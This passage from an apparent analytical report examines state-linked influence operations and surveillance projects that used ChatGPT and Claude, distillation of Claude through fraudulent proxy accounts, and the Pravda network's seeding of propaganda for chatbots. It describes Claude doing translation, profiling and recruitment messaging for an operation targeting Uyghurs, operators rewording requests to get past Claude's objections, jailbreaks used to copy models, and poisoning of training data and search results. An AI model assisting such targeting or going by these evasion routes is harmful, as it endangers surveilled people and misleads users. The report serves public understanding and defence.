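Dark Clark reached Category 5 because of the Polish politician's response. CNA also mentions public comments by politicians in other countries. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had reported disrupting. A Category 6 rating would have required more than the politician's suggestion, such as an actual entry ban.

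The scale is useful because outsiders can often observe these events but can rarely measure whether anyone changed their mind. However, a single remark by a politician can raise the rating of a whole operation, including the parts that nobody noticed. The scale also measures how messages spread between people, so it works poorly for propaganda written for chatbots to find, such as the Pravda network's.

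### Operations with small audiences

Most of the other operations reached far fewer people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. Its operators had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips about a power company's auctions. Fake accounts then posted these on X next to links to genuine news stories.

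The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments criticizing American trade policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping.

Most of these posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category 1. OpenAI has a direct interest in this subject, both because it needs data centres and because some of the related accounts spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that people were concerned about electricity prices before the campaign, and posts from China that drew so little engagement are no reason to doubt the Americans who share those concerns.

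Two months later OpenAI exposed a more elaborate Russian operation around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ChatGPT wrote social media posts that promoted the institute, while the articles on its website came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. An article on migration, for example, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

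The website also had an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's list included at least three current and former experts at her think tank who had never heard of the institute.

Typical posts got few views, though the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3. Dark Clark's centre was a more convincing front because it paid people to do real research.

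### Anthropic's nine influence cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude. One ran a network of about 70 fake news sites with invented reporters. More than 250 commenting accounts, most created in June and July 2025, promoted the sites' articles on X. Anthropic noticed the coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. The sites' 318 articles about Congo typically supported the Congolese government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network.

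Other cases had clearer links to a state. Anthropic traced three accounts to people working in or for named Iranian propaganda institutions. They used Claude to write campaign plans and operating manuals, and to turn government bulletins into posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. During Iran's war with the United States and Israel, one of the accounts attributed false claims to Western research institutes.

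Anthropic linked another operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, created a front organisation by copying the identity of a real Swiss one, and had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered it.

In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. They favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A second program scheduled YouTube uploads of videos made from the stories. This was one of the most automated operations in the group, but Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond the channels that posted them.

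Anthropic nevertheless placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3, because matching videos had appeared on several platforms. Under OpenAI's wording, an operation on several platforms belongs in Category 2 if real people do not share its content. A 3 from Anthropic therefore does not necessarily mean the same as a 3 from OpenAI, although Anthropic's rating of a Malaysian campaign does follow OpenAI's rule. A Kenyan operator who had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 was at the bottom of the scale. The tweets never got beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

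### Access to an audience

The Bangladeshi and Kenyan cases fit an argument Nimmo made in 2024, quoted in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. He said that AI lets propagandists produce more text and better translations but does not solve their main problem, which is getting that text in front of people in a credible way.

The best evidence for this comes from Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media brand with a large following on Telegram. An operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted them. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that the most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views and the least successful got 57. The largest account had more than 600,000 followers and the smallest had 827. This is only one batch of tweets, but because they all came from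 the same prompt, differences in the writing are unlikely to explain a gap in views of more than 2,600 to 1.

In Bogus Bylines, the same people used the same model for articles and comments on the same subject, but the articles reached Category 4 while the comments stayed in Category 2. Two Russian-linked operations in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) show a similar pattern. One published articles about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina. Most of its Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers, but regional news sites carried some of the articles, which put the operation at the low end of Category 4. The other invented an academic whose commentary appeared on African news websites, although its social media posts reached few people.

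But the ratings cannot prove that news outlets bring larger audiences. An operation gets a Category 4 rating when it reaches the news media, so an article in a small outlet qualifies however few people read it. Middle East Monitor's two million figure counts followers who might have seen a link, not readers.

Propagandists who work for an established outlet already have an audience. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. They used Claude as a kind of sub-editor, and at least some of its text went out on air. Anthropic's nine cases also include Radio Lengo Songo, a pro-Russian station in the Central African Republic. An established outlet does not guarantee a large audience, though. One of the Sputnik posts that Anthropic matched to Claude's output got only about 2,000 views on Telegram.

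Well-written text can also help an operation reach an audience. Linvill thinks AI did more for the Iranian operators than save them time, because it gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he believes they would have struggled to write a few years ago. Nimmo's argument therefore holds best for volume, since producing more text does little for an operation without an audience. A well-edited article and a good pitch, however, can persuade an editor to publish the operation's work.

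### Influence as a commercial service

Several of these operators were selling their services. The Malaysian campaign ran on a platform that Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company advertised it as a "military-grade" system for political operations. The platform's developers used Claude to combine census data with millions of voter records, so that customers could target messages on race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, which rewrote articles from Russian and Chinese state media without crediting them.

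Customers could choose how many fake views to add to a politician's posts. Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the prime minister's account. The company behind the platform also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic rated the campaign Category 2, although the platform's own dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official.

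Rybar's operator used ChatGPT to draft a list of services to offer unnamed clients, including networks of accounts and paid articles in French-language media. One proposed project in Africa had an annual budget of up to $600,000. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political tweets and advertisements for shops.

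Such contractors make attribution harder, since investigators may identify a company without learning who hired it. They also have an incentive to exaggerate. The Iranian group's view counts and the Malaysian dashboards measured activity that the sellers could inflate, and a client who wants secrecy cannot easily have an outsider check the figures.

### Surveillance systems on paper

Much of the early evidence on surveillance consists of plans. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user with apparent links to a Chinese government body who asked for help with a proposal for an "early warning" system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to track the travel of people whom the authorities classed as high-risk and connected to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Another user asked for promotional material for a tool that would scan Western social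 media for political and religious content. Neither request shows that a working system existed.

One of the "Tech and Tariffs" users similarly asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but gave no ideas for collecting it.

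Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had found an actual Chinese system for monitoring anti-Chinese posts on Western social networks in real time, which investigators called Peer Review. OpenAI noticed it because someone was using ChatGPT to fix errors in its code, according to Mezha's *OpenAI каже, що китайський ШІ стежить за критичними до країни постами*. The system appeared to run on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, so banning the ChatGPT account would not have shut it down.

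### Surveillance systems that users built with Claude

In one of Anthropic's cases from 2026, a single consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a platform that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks and compile dossiers on individuals. Claude helped design the software but did not analyse the dossiers.

Users in Iran built and released a malicious Firefox extension that collected people's identities from social networks. An Iranian unit also had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of posts, from which it selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Two Iranian units that shared no code or staff separately asked Claude for help with the same state case-management system, which suggests such use is becoming routine.

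Anthropic found a similar development in China, where a state security bureau had Claude write an internal manual on using AI for surveillance. An intelligence unit for religious affairs, which once needed many teams of analysts, now consisted of one office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. That number does not measure how accurate the investigations were.

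The most advanced operation targeted Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. The operator used separate tools to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to turn them into structured records in Chinese. These included profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble, separation from their families or political disillusionment. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure.

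The operator, who did not know Arabic, then tried to recruit informants by offering to pay for information about Uyghur military units. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the messages were convincing. Anthropic suspects that the results were meant for a case officer and assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

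Anthropic caught another project in its pilot stage in June 2026. Someone working for or on behalf of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. Claude sorted the people who wrote them by location, political leaning and demographic group, and rated its confidence in each judgement. The user also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. In 2023, Forbidden Stories reported on a leaked company brochure that described using such accounts to enter private chat groups and eventually break into people's devices. Anthropic found no evidence that the user had reached either stage against real targets.

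### What the models refused

Both companies' models refused some requests. When the "Data Center Bandwagon" group asked ChatGPT to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", it refused. In the Syrian operation, Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but it still did the translation and profiling and wrote the recruitment messages.

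In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability. A request to sort social media posts or translate a message can look like ordinary office work, and the model may not be able to tell that it involves someone being targeted.

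Some users can also avoid refusals by running other models themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The strategy behind such campaigns emphasises Chinese models that the authorities run on their own computers, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see the requests or ban the user.

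## Copying a model through its public interface

Some of the Chinese models that people run on their own computers may have gained part of their ability from the American models they replace. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of covertly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic said the companies got the answers by sending requests through its paid services, mostly from fraudulent accounts.

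### How distillation works

Distillation begins with choosing prompts. A company that wants a better programming model might gather a million programming tasks from public sources or its own customers, or have another model generate them. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer token by token. Whenever the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, training adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. After enough examples, the student also answers tasks outside the collection much as the teacher would.

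Distillation, as Google researchers described it in 2015, trained a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Today's version usually needs only the text that the teacher returns, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better description. A teacher can also grade a student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever scored well.

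Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace is more useful to someone copying the model than the answer alone. If a model is asked why a program crashes, its answer might be one corrected line, while the trace might contain three possible causes, a test of each, and the reasons two of them are wrong. A student model trained on the trace can learn a method that works on other programs. Anthropic found in its own experiments that the gains from distillation can extend to subjects that barely appear in the copied exchanges.

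Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but it doesn't reproduce the entire teacher model. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that stealing a model outright requires its weights, a file of numbers that probably takes up several terabytes. She also described ordinary uses of distillation, such as Google distilling its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions and academics distilling commercial models for research.

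The American companies object when someone uses their models' answers to build a competing product, which their terms of service forbid. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in *The Distillation Panic* (2026) that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard technique with the jailbreaks and false identities some companies use to carry it out. He worries that this confusion is driving legislation that could hurt American firms building on Chinese models.

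### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

The largest campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators it links to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, concentrated on software engineering and long tasks for agents. The operators collected Claude's reasoning along with its answers, and Anthropic believes Alibaba used this material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude directly for AI research, including work on new model designs.

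At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds.

In June, Anthropic had reported far fewer exchanges: 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to a company letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). If the two figures are comparable, at least 122 million more followed in the next eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign stayed fairly close to its peak for most of that time, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

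The September figures for five companies cover periods of very different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare. In the averages below, "May to July" is taken to mean all three months.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
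| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Those two weeks may have been unusually busy, however. In February, Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Some of the increase since then may be due to better detection.

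Google Threat Intelligence Group described a much smaller case that same month. Someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the attempt in real time and protected the full reasoning. It did not say who was responsible, but it reported similar attempts by researchers and private companies around the world, so the practice is not limited to Chinese actors.

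These counts are a crude measure of how much a student model learned. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, and some exchanges did not produce new answers to copy. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so companies there usually reach it through proxy services, known as transfer stations. A proxy service opens accounts in countries where Anthropic does business, using false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. It then resells access, forwarding each customer's request from one of these accounts and returning Claude's answer.

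The services spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms, so banning one account interrupts very little. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses and internet connections that looked like home connections. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that rival companies were buying from the same suppliers.

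Proxy services can see everything that passes through them, and some save and sell the conversations. A company that buys them can distil Claude without sending it a request. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts for training.

Anthropic also found that MiniMax, one of the three companies it had accused in February, ran a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set up the service to harvest conversations. That is plausible, but a reseller in China also has an ordinary commercial reason to sell models that its customers can't buy directly.

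### Customers whose questions went to Claude

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. A customer would ask Kimi a question, and Moonshot would forward it to Claude and present the answer as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected customers who were using its models through programming tools such as Claude Code.

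Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes all 23 million Moonshot and 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges as relayed requests. Anthropic gives those numbers as totals for the two distillation campaigns, so the number relayed may be much smaller.

Relaying gives a distiller prompts about customers' real problems, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It also sent the customers' data to an American company. One person, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working login details from several firms. DeepSeek's relayed traffic included login details for a Russian government database, sent by someone working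 with data from an agency linked to the defence ministry, and the work of engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force.

Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said an American company that did the same would face "a large privacy scandal".

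Xiaomi's customers got answers from Xiaomi's own models, but the company saved their sessions and later replayed them through Claude. The sessions contained names, contact information and company data from hundreds of people. Many had reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

China's internet regulator then opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that officials visited both companies and interviewed senior executives because Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States. The investigation suggests that the regulator found Anthropic's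 account credible enough to check, but it does not confirm that account.

### The replies and the evidence of state involvement

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. The Chinese government did respond to a similar accusation from Washington two days earlier, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms. China's Commerce Ministry called distillation "a common practice" and accused the United States of double standards, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry's response is a fair defence of distillation as a technique, but it does not justify the use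 of fake accounts.

The evidence against the companies themselves is fairly strong. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's earlier accounts to specific researchers, and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and later compared the campaign's timing with the company's published plans. Outsiders can't inspect these records, but OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation of their models. Toner told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of the practice among Chinese companies.

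The three agencies went further and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show effort but don't measure how much the models improved. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and credited their engineers with real innovation. According to a reader's comment on Interconnects, Lambert holds a similar view, that the effect is real but mixed and that DeepSeek's use of distillation was negligible. Both assessments were made before the summer campaigns, when the known numbers were far lower.

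Some details in the agencies' advisory are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1 first appeared in January. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have used them.

Evidence that the Chinese state was involved is much weaker. The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that they acted on government orders. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that an April White House memo accused "China-backed actors", but the memo's own phrase,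 quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, was "foreign entities, principally based in China". The regulator's investigation also makes it less likely that Beijing approved the relaying, which exposed the work of its own police.

### Commercial rivalry and national security

Much of the damage from distillation is commercial. A company that copies a rival's answers saves on research and can charge less. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its accusations. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers distillation a form of intellectual property theft that does not usually put ordinary users at risk, because it leaves the AI service and its users' data intact. The relaying, however, exposed customers' data.

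American developers' complaints about copying are also awkward, because authors and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) argues that Washington's policy aims to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests.

Anthropic wants the government to treat unauthorised distillation as a national security issue. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese developers close part of the resulting gap. But export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are possible, according to The Tribune's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

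The security argument depends on how the copied abilities are used. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found that Chinese organisations use or propose to use distilled models for surveillance, military and cyber operations. But a model can be distilled from a Chinese model, so the finding does not show how much these organisations gained from American models.

Zhipu's conduct is more direct evidence, because the company deliberately tried to copy an ability that American developers restrict for safety reasons. Before it released GLM 5.3, its researchers built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and had another American company's best model solve them, with Claude Opus 4.6 grading the answers. According to Anthropic, they had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards against hacking interfered.

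### Safeguards in the copied model

Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model. This is certainly true of safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account bans, because they run on Anthropic's systems. The claim is harder to assess for refusals, because the distilled model could learn to refuse from examples of Claude refusing, but someone who asks Claude only for help with programming will collect few such examples.

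Distillation can also weaken the safety training a student model already has. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families were trained on harmless instructions and answers. They got better at their tasks but complied more often with harmful requests.

Copying a model's refusals may not make the copy safer either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that student models became easier to jailbreak after training on safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Only 3.1% of jailbreaks worked on o1-mini itself, and the researchers suspect that distillation magnified its small weaknesses.

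However, the losses are uneven. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the rate of stereotyped answers rose from 4.91% to 10.50%, while toxicity rose only from 17.72% to 20.28%. Protection of private data improved, and the leak rate fell from 96.53% to 49.70% in one test that tried to make the models reveal such data.

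These experiments were much smaller than the campaigns against Claude, so their results may not carry over to the models that Alibaba and Moonshot release. A company can also add its own safety training after distillation, or restrictions like DeepSeek's on political subjects. Distillation doesn't ensure that a copy will be safe, but a copy won't necessarily lack safeguards.

### Detection and its cost to ordinary users

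A single distillation request can look harmless. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts with the same payment details or synchronised timing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other warning signs, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately.

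A business that runs agents overnight can produce the same pattern. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, points out that it is hard to tell from traffic whether a customer intends to train a model on the answers. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too. Anthropic has not given an error rate for the classifiers it uses to find distillers.

When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It now tries to trace accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity, which is a burden for honest customers flagged by mistake.

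Another defence is to show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, as Claude and Gemini now do. This makes saved transcripts less useful for training another model. Because the change applies to all users, it also leaves less information for a programmer who wants to know why the model made a mistake, or a researcher checking how it reached a conclusion.

The American agencies also recommend that providers defend against distillers by subtly altering their answers or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the altered answers as a measure for "high-confidence" cases, but the summary of the advisory recommends them for "suspected" ones. A customer mistaken for a distiller may unknowingly go on paying for worse answers and relying on them, whereas a customer banned by mistake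 would know about it and could complain.

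## The Pravda network: propaganda written for chatbots to find

Outsiders can also make a chatbot's answers worse without tampering with the model, by publishing text it is likely to read. Researchers suspect this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a large group of websites that copy and automatically translate pro-Russian material. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign influence campaigns, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

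### Millions of articles and very few readers

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, February 2025) counted 182 domains and subdomains, which made up 97 distinct sites. Many target a country, while others target speakers of a language such as Basque, an organisation such as NATO, or a leader such as Emmanuel Macron. The sites only repost articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels. The translations can be careless. One article in Chinese spelled BRICS as "BRIKS", as if transliterated from Russian.

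The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half the articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The true number was probably higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Others have repeated the estimate as a count for 2024, although the sample dates from January and February 2025.

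Hardly anyone reads these articles. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked to the network had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes doesn't work.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's intended readers were probably programs, such as the crawlers that collect web pages for search engines and training datasets, and called the technique "LLM grooming". It also considered two other motives that could coexist with this one. The network might be saturating the internet so that people come across its stories somewhere, or it might be making each story appear to come from several sources, since people tend to believe claims they have seen repeatedly.

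The evidence that the Pravda network was designed to influence chatbots is indirect. Viginum found that the sites were built to rank well in search engines, but this also attracts human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", but he was describing his own strategy. The sites are unpleasant to use, but this may be because a contractor paid by the article would have little reason to improve them.

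### Training data and live search

Text from the network can reach a chatbot's answers through training data or live web search. If a crawler saves a page and a developer includes it in training data, the page slightly changes the model's weights. The chatbot may then repeat the page's claims months later, with no link to the source. A chatbot can also find the page through a live search when a user asks a question. This can happen soon after publication, and the chatbot often cites the page. Unlike a prompt injection, the page needs no hidden instructions, because it works when the chatbot accepts its claims as true.

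Some of the network's articles have entered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). That is still a tiny share of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release, and developers filter the archive before they train on it. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned these articles because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of them existed.

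DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving Llama the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model completed a 2023 RT article about supposed American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But Llama reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl saved most articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, as empty pages because their sites load text with JavaScript, which its crawler does not run.

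The best evidence that training data can carry a government's message comes from ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies and found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the media were less free. The researchers acknowledged in Good Authority that none of the six studies could prove the cause alone, but they found the combination compelling. Developers have few alternatives to state media in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in a large collection of web pages.

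Live search became more important as more chatbots gained access to the web. In August 2024, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions about false news claims in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. A year later they answered every question, but the share of answers repeating a false claim had risen from 18% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

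### A question about the River Tisza

Matryoshka, a Russian operation that impersonates credible sources, falsely cited Human Rights Watch for the claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the River Tisza into Hungary to avoid conscription. Eleven Pravda sites carried the story, as did other pro-Kremlin sources. If a user asks a chatbot why so many die there, it might search for "Tisza", "450" and "Human Rights Watch". Human Rights Watch has no matching page because it never made the claim, and newspapers seldom cover fabricated reports. The search can therefore return pages that closely match the question and all agree, and the model may treat these copies as independent reports.

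*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude confirmed the figure when NewsGuard tested this claim in April 2026. Claude cited the Slovak Pravda site and a 2024 RT article. The RT article reported 45 deaths in the river, not 450 a month, which contradicted Claude's answer. Ukrainian officials had said in March that 70 people had died illegally crossing any of the country's borders since February 2022.

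Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. Chatbots do much better on major events than on data voids. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, all except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, showed that a small change in a question can greatly affect whether a chatbot cites the Pravda network. They asked four chatbots, eight times each, whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that journalists have widely debunked. None of the answers cited the network. When they asked the same question about Armenia, Microsoft's Copilot cited the network in all eight of its answers.

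### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network. Each chatbot got three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Some of the disinformation requests included instructions for getting around safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

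Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to false stories on Pravda sites, and some of those debunked the claim, so most of the roughly 150 false answers did not link to the network. Two of the chatbots did not cite sources, so the share of answers that drew on Pravda may have been higher. But Pravda copies its stories, so a chatbot could have found the same claims on RT or elsewhere.

Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots on 22 April 2025 for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* study that included the Armenian question. They put 13 neutral yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited Pravda, but only four did both. Copilot gave 28 of the answers that cited Pravda, and Grok gave the other six. Gemini never cited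 Pravda but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so counting citations is a poor way to find out which chatbot is most often wrong.

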